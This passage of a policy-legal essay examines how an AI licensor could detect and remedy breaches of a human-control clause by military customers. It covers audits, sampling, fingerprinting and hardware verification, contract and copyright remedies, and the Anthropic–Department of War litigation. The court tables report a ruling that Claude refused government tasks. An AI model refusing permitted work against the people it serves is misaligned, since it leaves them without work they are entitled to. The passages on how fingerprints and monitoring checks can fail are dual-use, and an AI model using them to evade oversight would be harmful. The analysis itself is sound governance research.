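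The chain proves only that a record has not changed since the army sent the hash. It cannot show whether an officer looked at a vehicle before approving it as a target, and it contains nothing about an attack that nobody recorded.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a fuller system, which would also suit drones that lose contact. An officer's approval of a mission plan becomes a signed and registered legal document. Before every manoeuvre, a chip in the drone checks it against the plan's limits and stores the result, then sends the stored results when the drone reconnects. The proposal leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper. Approving a mission plan would also not satisfy the illustrative clause, which requires approval of a particular target or small group of targets. But the same kind of record could show whether a drone attacked only the launcher that an officer had approved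 before the link failed.

### Auditors and inspectors general

A licensor could ask for a third-party auditor to check the records on the army's premises, using staff with security clearances. The auditor would choose which records to examine, compare them with the drone footage and radio traffic, and question some of the officers. The licensor would receive only the result, for example that four out of 300 approvals relied on a single old source. Both sides should have to agree on the auditor, because an army that can dismiss its auditor on its own will tend to get a friendly one.

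The auditor would also need access to the integrator's records. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, questions whether the Pentagon itself has the data to monitor how its AI systems perform, since so many are proprietary. If the software company holds the log of what an officer opened before approving a target, an auditor with a right to inspect only the army's files will not see it.

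The Pentagon also has an inspector general, an internal watchdog with cleared staff and a legal right to demand records. The office has dealt with military AI before, in a January 2022 report on the management of Project Maven's contracts. It does not need the licensor's permission or money. But the licensor cannot order an investigation, and the Secretary can stop one that involves operational plans or intelligence, although he must tell Congress why. The president can also remove the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025.

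### What 300 records can show

Auditors can find faulty approval records by checking a random sample. Suppose 1% of the records are faulty, for instance because the officer opened no independent source. Each randomly chosen record then has a 0.99 chance of being sound, and the chance that 300 are all sound is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. An auditor who checks 300 records therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. If a share *p* of the records is faulty and the auditor checks *n* of them, the probability of finding at least one fault is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

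| Share of faulty records | Chance that 300 checks find a fault | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |

The size of the archive hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. For a strike cell that makes 21,600 decisions in a month, 300 checks are enough for a first look, which takes 100 hours at 20 minutes per check.

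Even if the auditor finds no faults in 300 records, almost 1% of the month's approvals could still be faulty, or about 200 in total. This calculation holds only if auditors recognise every fault they see. If they miss half, the chance of finding at least one falls from 95% to 78%.

Auditors should pick most of the records at random, because only a random sample supports this calculation. They can add a second group of suspicious records, such as those of very quick approvals, strikes near houses, or strikes on targets that an officer had earlier refused. That group is more likely to contain breaches, but its fault rate does not apply to the rest of the archive.

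Sampling the archive cannot reveal attacks that were never recorded. If the army makes 200 attacks without recording them, an auditor will find none of them, whether the sample is 300 records or all 21,600. The auditor needs a second list that somebody else made for a different purpose.

### Counting the weapons

Weapons records can supply that list. Armies count their missiles and bombs because they have to replace them, and aircraft crews report what they dropped, where and when. For each weapon that left the stock, an auditor can look for an approval with a matching time and place.

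Suppose an army releases 2,000 weapons in a month and 20 of them have no approval record. A computer can check every release against the approval records, so it should find all 20. If people have to check by hand, a random sample of 300 releases still has about a 96% chance of including at least one of the 20.

The lists will not match one to one. An artillery unit may fire six shells at one launcher, and under the illustrative clause a single approval can cover a group of up to twelve targets. Some weapons also miss, fail or hit something else. The clause requires approval only when the model helped, so a release without a record might come from an attack that did not involve the model. The simplest solution is for the army to create a short record of every attack, stating whether the model was used. An army may well find this excessive for a supplier's contract, although the records would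 also help commanders investigate their own mistakes.

Stock records are imperfect too, as the overdue inventories of weapons sent to Ukraine showed. They are still a useful check on approval records, because the supply officers who keep them have no particular reason to care how somebody approved a target. Somebody has to explain any discrepancy between the two sets of records.

### Models that anyone can download

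With open weights, the licensor has no log or auditor and usually doesn't know who the user is. Most breaches will therefore be discovered by accident or because someone involved reveals them.

The best-known case came to light through a published paper. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early version of Meta's Llama to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. The researchers had named Llama as their starting point in a paper that June. They adapted the model with about 100,000 records of military dialogue so it could help process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy.

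Meta's ban covered all military use, so the paper alone was enough to reveal a breach. It would not have revealed a breach of a human-control clause, because the researchers described a chatbot and nothing in the paper showed that anyone had used it to choose a target, let alone without an officer's approval. Papers also contain only what their writers are willing to publish, and this one was public for months before the press noticed it.

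When nobody says which model was used, a fingerprint may identify it. *SELF* (2025) and similar methods look for features that a modified copy inherits from the original. *SELF* uses the model's weights, so the investigator needs access to them. Other methods use only the model's answers. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes one in which the licensor makes a small edit to the model before release, and an investigator later recovers a hidden identity from its answers to ordinary questions. This is useful against a company that offers the model to the public, but an investigator can't question a model on an enemy's military network.

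*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also explains that extensive further training can change a model's weights so much that some fingerprinting methods no longer recognise it. *SELF* criticises some earlier weight-based methods for producing too many false matches, which is serious if the result is an accusation that an army broke a licence. Even a correct match shows only where the model came from, not what it did or who approved the attack.

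Investigators could get the weights from captured equipment. Ukrainian military intelligence takes apart Russian drones and publishes lists of their parts, and in 2025 it identified an Nvidia computing module in the V2U, a drone that can search for targets by itself. A module like that may still hold the recognition software, unless the crash destroyed it. But the drone would contain no language model if it relied on a distant server, or if it used a small recognition program that learned from images a language model had labelled. The people who recover the drone are usually at war with its owner, so a licensor would want an independent laboratory to repeat the analysis.

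Whistleblowers can tell an investigator how officers made their decisions, which none of this equipment can reveal. Outsiders know about the alleged 20-second checks on people marked by Lavender because six intelligence officers talked to a journalist. Whistleblowers can also report breaches on an army's own network or on a hosted service. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, describes whistleblower programmes as simple and ready to use but uncertain in effect, because much depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

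American law protects members of the armed forces who report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general. Telling a software company is much riskier, since the report could be a crime if it contains classified information. A contract could reduce this problem by naming the cleared auditor as a lawful recipient and having the government agree in writing. A foreign army that downloaded the model will have no such arrangement.

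### Proving compliance without revealing targets

An army's main objection to audits is that they expose secrets. Researchers are working on ways to prove that somebody followed a rule without revealing the underlying data. One is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that proves a statement is true while revealing nothing else. In *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) built a framework for auditing AI systems this way. They consider full proofs most suitable for audits on demand, where the extra confidentiality justifies the overhead.

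An army could prove that in every approval record in the hash chain the approval came before the shot, without revealing a target, a place or an officer's name. Comparing two times takes very little computing. Proving that a particular large model produced a particular answer is far harder, and Ansari estimates that this is roughly five to ten years away.

Breaches are harder to detect when the source is secret. The illustrative clause requires an officer to check the age of an independent source, and a licensor might want proof that a satellite image was recent without seeing the image. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies this kind of question, in which a checker must verify a claim about confidential data. It builds on earlier work that found limits to how short such a check can be when a computation relies on outside information. A proof about a record is also only as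 reliable as the record. If the software logged the image as open but the officer did not look at it, the proof would show only what was logged.

Other research looks for ways to prove what a computer did. Some chips have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that can certify which program ran inside it. An army could use one to show that it ran the approved version of the targeting software, with the approval step still in place. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds this more suitable for small checks on a single chip than for whole clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for checks between states. It also describes a more modest method, in which a verifier repeats part of the declared work and compares the results.

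*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting all data that enters or leaves a cluster of AI computers. On a military network, an auditor could use these fingerprints to check whether the request log was complete. The method does not cover computers the army has not declared.

Much of this work may not help detect small-scale use. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including security features in chips, devices that monitor chips, interviews and national intelligence. They designed these for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. A strike cell that nominates a few hundred targets a day needs only a tiny fraction of that computing power, and its use could fall within a power meter's margin of error. They think chip features and network monitors might still work at this scale, but both need much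 more development.

The closest proposal to a human-control clause concerns the weapon itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could use special hardware to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop "in some sense". That phrase leaves open what the human must do, which a contract has to specify. Hardware could probably prove that a drone waits for a signal from an officer's console before it attacks, but not that the officer looked at the target first.

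Ansari concludes that none of the twenty methods is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and wants to deceive. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgment, and a second person checked only seven of them, but nothing in the other research contradicts the conclusion. It is discouraging for any licensor with a military customer, and matters most when the army is foreign and hostile. An army that signed the clause in good faith is more likely to become careless than to forge its archive, and ordinary audits detect carelessness reasonably well.

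Arms-control inspectors can measure physical things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that AI has no equivalent measurement that experts on all sides would accept. Matching approvals against weapons provides some physical evidence, since an auditor can check whether a missile has left the stock. Nuclear inspectors can also treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as Baker and colleagues note. A licensor could ask for the same rule, so that an army that turns the auditor away is in breach even if nobody sees the records.

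## What can a licensor do after a breach?

Suppose an auditor finds that a drone manufacturer has used a licensed model, run on its own computers, to attack targets that nobody approved. This is the easiest case for a licensor because a private company has none of the government's legal protections. The licensor can sue for breach of contract and, if the licence has the right wording, may also be able to sue for copyright infringement, which is a much stronger claim. *Against Copyright Customization* (Rub, 2022) explains that a contract claim normally brings only compensation for a loss, and only from the party that broke the contract. A copyright owner can also get court orders to stop the use (injunctions), the infringer's profits or statutory damages of up to $150,000, and can sue people who knowingly helped.

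### Conditions and covenants

The licensor's claim depends partly on whether the broken term is a condition or a covenant. A condition limits the permission itself, so anyone who breaks it is using the model without permission. A covenant is a separate promise, and breaking it gives the licensor only a contract claim. "You may run the model provided that an officer approves each target" has the form of a condition, while "You may run the model, and you shall have an officer approve each target" has the form of a covenant. The "shall not" in the illustrative clause also has the form of a covenant.

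The leading case in favour of licensors is *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (Hochberg, 2008). Robert Jacobsen's group gave away software for programming the chips in model locomotives. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product, leaving out the authors' names, the copyright notices and the required description of changes. A trial judge saw only a possible breach of contract and refused an injunction. Hochberg, writing for a federal appeals court, overturned that decision because the licence allowed copying "provided that" users met its terms, and under California law those words usually create a condition. Both sides had admitted that there might be no way to calculate contract damages, and Hochberg wrote that without injunctions such restrictions might be "rendered meaningless".

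Two years later another appeals court limited when breaching a licence counts as copyright infringement. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, a company sold a bot that played the online game World of Warcraft while its owner was away, although the game's terms banned bots. Blizzard, the game's maker, argued that players who used the bot lost their licence and so infringed its copyright, because running a program copies it into the computer's memory. The court disagreed. According to Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions Versus Contract Covenants* (2011), the court held that a licensee infringes only by exceeding the licence "in a manner that implicates one of the licensor's exclusive statutory rights", such as copying or distribution. Otherwise, any software company could turn behaviour it disliked into infringement.

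*Ninth Circuit's Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case* (2010), on Eric Goldman's blog, raised the question of how this fits with Jacobsen's victory. One answer is that Katzer broke rules about copying and distributing the files, while the ban on bots was a rule about how to play the game. A human-control clause is more like the ban on bots, since approving a target has nothing to do with copying a model.

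The law is not fully settled. Rub read the 46 decisions that had applied the *MDY* test by July 2021 and found none that tried to explain in general terms when a breach counts as infringement. Many judges asked only whether the licensee broke the licence and then did something that copyright law reserves to the owner. Under that approach, the drone manufacturer could be liable for infringement, because it copies the model's weights into memory every time it runs the model.

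Rub also points out that Blizzard might have met the test by forbidding people to play "while a bot is running". A licensor could similarly withhold permission to load the model on a system that can fire without an officer's approval. A judge may well refuse to let so much depend on phrasing. This approach also wouldn't work for a hosted model, because the customer never copies the weights.

### Does copyright protect model weights?

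A licensor can sue for copyright infringement only if copyright protects the model's weights, and it may not. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) gives two reasons. American copyright requires a human author, but an automated training process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights, and engineers control them only indirectly, through the training data and methods. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

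A licensor could reply that copyright protects object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though people can't read that either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote. They accept that the software used to run a model probably has copyright protection, but a licensee can replace it fairly easily. A licensor could also argue that its model contains copies of works the company owns. That argument would be awkward in court for a company that is also fighting writers' claims that its models contain copies of their works.

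In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear a copyright appeal over a picture whose maker had named his AI software as the author (Holland & Knight, 2026). That left the requirement of a human author in place, but the case was not about model weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), published in August, still found no settled precedent on whether copyright protects weights and considered protection unlikely. A licensor should therefore write a contract that works even if copyright does not apply.

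Trade secret law may be a better option for weights that the licensor has kept confidential. The federal statute covers some uses of a secret by someone who had a duty to limit its use, and a human-control clause arguably creates such a duty. The statute doesn't protect open weights, which are no longer secret, and it exempts otherwise lawful activity by the government.

### What the manufacturer would owe

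A negotiated contract binds the manufacturer whether or not anyone owns a copyright. Some courts refuse to enforce contract terms that forbid copying what copyright law leaves free, but they are less likely to reject a human-control clause on that ground because it restricts how people use weapons. An open-weights licence may not even bind everyone who uses the model, because people often re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and someone who downloads such a copy may never have agreed to anything. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted its first Llama model, but gave up as copies spread. In late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no company that had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use term for its model.

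Even after a clear breach, the licensor would struggle to prove damages. Contract damages put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. If the manufacturer paid its $5 million fee on time, the licensor has the same $5 million it would have had without the breach. The injuries of the people who were bombed are not the licensor's loss. The licensor may lose customers or staff after a scandal, but it would have to prove how many left for that reason and what they were worth. Rub gives the example of Goldman Sachs, which once released a free font on condition that nobody used it to disparage the bank. If somebody had, the bank would have struggled to show any loss.

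A licensor would struggle to prove its loss from an unapproved strike, so the contract can set agreed damages, a sum that the parties fix beforehand. American courts generally enforce such a sum if it is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it, but not if it is a penalty. A sum of $50 million per unapproved strike would look like a penalty. It would be safer to add up the costs that a breach would cause, for example $600,000 for an outside investigation, $900,000 for retesting the system and $500,000 for checking other military customers, for a total of $2 million per incident.

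Because money is a poor remedy, the licensor also has a fairly good argument for an injunction, even without copyright. A court can order the manufacturer to stop, and can fine it if it disobeys.

Suspension is faster. With a hosted model, the licensor can switch off the targeting software's account without cutting off the payroll department. If the model runs on the manufacturer's own computers, the licensor can only withhold updates and support. Termination still has some legal value in that case, because a manufacturer that keeps running the model afterwards has no licence. If the weights are protected by copyright, the licensor then no longer needs to show a connection between approving targets and copying.

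### When the licensee is the US government

Defence procurement rules have long required the Department to buy commercial software under the licences "customarily provided to the public", unless these conflict with federal procurement law or fail to meet users' needs. A human-control clause in such a licence can therefore bind the government, but the terms for enforcing it are more vulnerable to being overridden. When the government buys through the General Services Administration, its central buying agency, a standard clause stops a supplier from suspending or revoking the government's rights unless the contract allows it. A supplier that suspects a breach must make a claim and keep performing the contract.

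Agreed damages are also difficult. The Anti-Deficiency Act forbids officials to commit money that Congress has not provided, so a promise to pay $2 million per strike with no upper limit would probably be invalid. A capped sum with funds set aside might be valid, but a contracting officer may not agree to it.

The Contract Disputes Act sets out the procedure for most procurement contracts:

1. The contractor sends a written claim to the contracting officer, the official responsible for the contract.
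2. The officer decides within 60 days, or for claims above $100,000 may instead set a reasonable date for the decision.
3. The contractor can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within 12 months.

The standard clause for commercial purchases requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is resolved, which may take years. The clause's usual wording covers disputes "arising under" the contract, so a licensor could argue that a claim for the government's own breach only relates to the contract and falls outside the duty. But a licensor that stops work will be in default if a judge later disagrees.

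A licensor can ask for the "interpretation of contract terms" instead of money, and the court can declare what a term means. A declaration that a ten-minute countdown does not count as approval might be more useful to a licensor than damages, because it would settle the question for later attacks. But the court will not normally order the government to carry out the contract.

Congress lets the Department use other-transaction agreements for research and prototypes, and in some cases for production afterwards. These are not procurement contracts, so the Contract Disputes Act and the standard duty to keep performing do not apply automatically, and the parties can write their own terms on disputes. A licensor that wants an effective right to suspend should ask for it in one of these agreements. The Department would have to agree, and it could ask for a duty to keep performing in return.

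A licensor has weaker copyright remedies against the US government than against a private company. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498(b), the copyright owner can only sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims and can't get an injunction. The same rule applies when a contractor, such as an integrator, infringes for the government with its authorisation or consent, so the licensor can't avoid the rule by suing the contractor instead.

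Damages may be small, as they were in the US Navy's dispute with the German company Bitmanagement. The Navy installed a 3D graphics program on more than 400,000 computers but did not use the tracking software meant to limit the number of simultaneous users. In 2021 an appeals court held that using the tracking software was a condition of the Navy's licence, so Bitmanagement had a valid infringement claim. The trial court then awarded $154,400, or less than 40 cents per computer, based mainly on how many people had actually used the program. A licensor whose model nominated 60 targets without the required approvals could expect a court to calculate damages in a similar way. The Department would already have paid for the use, and it's hard to see what extra price a court would put on the missing approvals.

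### State secrets

Evidence of how an army chose its targets is often secret, and that secrecy can end a case before anyone decides who was right. In 1988 the Navy gave General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas a $4.8 billion contract to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011) recounts. The companies fell behind schedule, and the Navy ended the contract and demanded back money it had already paid. The companies argued in their defence that the government had withheld what it knew about stealth technology.

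*State Secrets and Today's Supreme Court Decision* (Chesney, 2011) explains that the Supreme Court unanimously held that no court could hear the defence, because litigating it would have revealed state secrets. No court could hear the contract claim either, because it could not be separated from the defence. The Court left both sides where they had stood when the suit began, so the Navy could not recover its payments from the companies. It reasoned that both sides "must have assumed the risk" of secrets preventing a decision, as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*. Spiers, in *General Dynamics Corporation v. United States*, called the ruling an "unnecessary distortion" of the state secrets privilege.

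The ruling does not stop every lawsuit about a classified contract. Lawyers with clearances can argue some of these cases in closed court, and a court may not need secret evidence to decide what a clause means. But the ruling could well stop a lawsuit about who approved which target. If a court leaves the parties as they are, the result depends on who has the money and who controls the model. On a customer-run network, the Department has the model and can keep using it. A host that has already suspended the service is in a better position. If the Department sued it for stopping work, the host would argue that the approvals were missing. If that defence depended on secret evidence, the Department's claim could fail, as the Navy's did, but the host would first need enough public evidence to make the defence look valid.

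### Integrators, victims and campaigners

Only a party to a federal contract can bring a claim under the Contract Disputes Act, so a licensor whose contract is with an integrator or a cloud provider has to rely on that company to bring one. An integrator can bring a claim on the licensor's behalf, but generally only for something the integrator would itself owe the licensor. It also has little commercial reason to accuse the government, its biggest customer, of unlawful killing.

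This arrangement gives the licensor more freedom to suspend or terminate for a breach, because its contract with the integrator is private, unless that contract repeats the duty to keep performing in the government's contract. The licensor can also claim agreed damages from the integrator if the integrator accepted responsibility for the military's conduct and did not merely promise reasonable efforts. But the integrator must still deliver a working system, so it will probably replace the model with one from a less demanding supplier.

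People injured in a strike would find it very hard to sue on the licence. Courts rarely treat members of the public as intended beneficiaries of a government contract unless the text clearly gives them rights, and the Department has good reason to refuse such text. Suing the government for wrongful death is also unlikely to help, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims from combat activities in wartime and claims arising in foreign countries. The military sometimes makes voluntary payments to families. Victims could sue the licensor or the integrator, though they would have little reason to sue a licensor that had tried to stop the attacks. Courts have often shielded contractors involved in combat operations, but that protection is weakest when the contractor disobeyed the military.

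Campaigners have even weaker grounds to sue, because they are neither parties to the licence nor victims of the breach. They can request documents, lobby Congress and publicise what they find. A licensor could promise the public that it will report any breach it learns of. Campaigners could then hold it to that promise, though secrecy rules would limit what the licensor could report.

### The same breach in England

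English law is more willing to enforce this sort of clause. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had suffered no direct loss. An agreed sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in seeing the promise kept. A licensor that does not want its model to kill people without a human decision surely has such an interest, so it could defend a higher sum than the $2 million calculated from costs.

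If the licensee is the Ministry of Defence, the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 bars a court from issuing an injunction in an ordinary contract case. The court can instead declare the parties' rights, much as in America. Since 2013, English judges in civil cases have also been able to examine sensitive evidence in a closed hearing, where a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the interests of the excluded side. The licensor might never learn why it won or lost, but the closed hearing gives it a better chance of getting a decision.

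English law also lets someone outside a contract enforce a term made for their benefit. A licensor named in the integrator's contract with the ministry could use this right against the ministry. The ministry's standard conditions exclude the right, so someone would have to negotiate it back in.

### A strike in the newspaper

Suppose a company supplies its model directly to the US Department of War for use on a classified network that the Department runs. The Department pays $30 million in advance for a year under an ordinary procurement contract that contains the illustrative clause. In March a newspaper, citing two officers, reports that a strike cell's software treated the model's target nominations as approved unless somebody rejected them within ten minutes. The cell attacked 60 targets this way.

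The company asks for the 60 approval records. The Department replies that they are classified. After 30 days the clause presumes that nobody approved the targets, which looks like a strong position for the company. But the Department can say that its evidence to the contrary is a state secret. By the logic of *General Dynamics*, a court that cannot hear a valid defence may refuse to decide the claim, whatever the contract presumes. The company's options then look like this:

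| Remedy | Main obstacle | Likely end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | The company still has its $30 million and cannot show a loss | A token sum at best |
| Agreed damages | They need a cap and funding, and the breach needs proof | Perhaps a settlement, if the contract includes them |
| Declaration | The Department may say that even the software's design is secret | A ruling that a countdown is not approval, possibly after years |
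| Copyright | Weights may have no protection | A small payment while the use continues |
| Injunction | Courts do not normally order the government to perform a contract | None |
| Suspension | The company cannot reach the network and must keep performing | The installed model keeps running |
| Refusing to renew | The company loses the revenue | The Department gets no newer model, and may keep the old one |

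The declaration is probably the best legal option because the company can phrase its question without mentioning any targets. The clause expressly rules out approval by countdown, so the Department may prefer to change its software rather than argue.

Refusing to renew is the only step the company can take without a judge or the Department's cooperation. It works slowly, and how much pressure it puts on the Department depends on how much better the next model is. The contract should also require the Department to delete the old weights when the term ends. The company couldn't check the deletion, but an officer would have to sign a statement that it had been done.

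### Could OpenAI terminate?

OpenAI says that if the Department breaks the agreement, the company could terminate it, "as with any contract". This is credible in practice because OpenAI, unlike the company in the example above, hosts the model and could end the service at once.

Standard commercial procurement terms let the government terminate a contract because the supplier failed to perform or simply because the government no longer wants the product. A supplier with a complaint can use the claims procedure but usually has to keep working. A sufficiently serious breach by the government can excuse the supplier from further work, but the supplier has to judge correctly whether the breach is that serious. If it is wrong, the government can treat the stoppage as a default and may charge it the extra cost of a replacement.

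OpenAI may have negotiated a right to terminate its February 2026 deal with the Pentagon. Its $200 million Pentagon agreement from June 2025 was an other-transaction agreement, in which the parties can include such a right. OpenAI does not specify in its account of the 2026 deal what kind of agreement it is, and the published passages contain no termination clause.

OpenAI would also have to identify a breach, which is difficult because its clause is worded conditionally. If it found the same ten-minute countdown in its logs, it would have to name a law or policy that required a human to approve those targets, and it might need classified documents to prove the violation.

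The licensor's best course would be to suspend only the targeting software, give written notice and ask for a ruling on the clause, while the rest of the Department kept its service. A court would find that easier to excuse than a complete shutdown. The licensor would still risk losing federal work, since the government has already cut off another AI company in a dispute over similar terms.

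## Can a government refuse such terms, and should a company set them?

Anthropic lost its federal work, and its dispute with the Department of War is the best test so far of what happens when a supplier will not drop a human-control clause. A government can decline to buy on such terms, but the two courts that heard Anthropic's lawsuits disagreed about how much further it may go.

### From accepted limits to an ultimatum

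The Department accepted the restrictions for about two years. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, under terms that always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The court found no sign that the Department considered the restrictions a security risk at the time.

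The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth turned this demand into the general any-lawful-use policy, in a section of his AI strategy memo headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". His staff had until 8 July to carry it out. The policy is convenient for a buyer with many suppliers, because officers don't have to remember which uses each company forbids.

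Under Secretary Emil Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei wrote that his proposals came from understanding how the models behave and fail, not from doubts about the Department's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic asked for in these talks. In a memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain", but did not explain where he got this. Three weeks later he said it came from a meeting on 4 December at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders demanded a real-time phone call for exceptions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that the company had sought more than its usage policy. If Michael remembers the meeting correctly, the two sides may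 have understood the same offer differently. Anthropic could regard an exception by phone as a concession because it loosens a ban, while a commander facing incoming missiles would see the need for a company's permission as a veto.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said other vendors had never raised such concerns. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk unless it accepted all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

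Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, which called Anthropic's product a risk, and declared that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Both men allowed up to six months for a transition, during which the Department could keep using the product.

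### Two statutes, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws on 3 March. One, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets him exclude a supplier from the Department's national security systems. The other, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, comes from a 2018 law on supply-chain security and covers information technology more generally. An analysis in Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025.

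Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review action under § 4713, so Anthropic had to sue there as well as in California. Lin suspended the government's measures in the California case on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the § 4713 order while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

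The final rulings went opposite ways:

| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | § 3252 | § 4713 |
| Whose conduct can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data or other manipulation |
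| Did Anthropic meet the definition? | No, because it stated its terms openly and nothing suggested that it planned sabotage | Yes, because Claude had refused government tasks and a contract dispute left its use in doubt |
| Free speech | The government punished public criticism | The Department reacted to the refusal of an essential contract term |
| Notice | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
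| Result | The designation, the government-wide ban and the ban on business with military contractors were unlawful | The exclusion stands |

Part of the difference comes from the statutes, since "any person" is a much easier test to meet than "an adversary". "Manipulate" also leaves room for argument. Under its broad dictionary definition, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks has manipulated how the model works. Next to "sabotage" and "maliciously", though, the word suggests something hidden or hostile. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the Washington judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

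The courts also disagreed about motive. Lin had strong evidence of retaliation. Nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" in his announcement. The regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the one in the record came from Michael, who was negotiating against the company. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. Lin thought the government was negotiating in private while making an example of Anthropic in public.

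Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, treated the refused term as the cause of the dispute. He is right that it would not have arisen without the refusal, but that doesn't explain why the government went beyond ending its own contracts. He also was not ruling on the widest measures, which were the subject of Lin's case.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

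### What the rulings leave open

Neither court held that a human-control clause is invalid or that the Department may ignore one it has signed. The courts also did not have to define "lethal autonomous warfare" or decide the consequences of a breach. The Department spent three months trying to remove such a clause, which suggests that it considered the terms binding.

Lin accepted that the Department may choose its AI supplier, and her ruling does not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. So although Anthropic won, the ruling gives no licensor a right to sell to the military on its own terms. If the Department agreed to something like the illustrative clause, neither ruling would prevent the clause from taking effect.

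Insisting on such terms is now riskier. While the Washington ruling stands, a supplier that openly refuses a term may lose its work for the Department and also its place in other contractors' products. CCIA, a trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Its members sell to the government, so it has an interest in a narrow definition, but the concern is reasonable. OpenAI's agreement leaves the company full discretion over its own safety systems. If OpenAI ever had a dispute with the Department, a lawyer could describe those systems much as Katsas described Claude's restrictions.

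On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The request was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. Under the court's rules, granting it would normally cancel the September judgment while the judges reconsider.

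Until then both rulings apply. Other federal agencies can use Claude, and a defence contractor can use it for work unrelated to the military, but the Department can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for the Department.

### The case for the government

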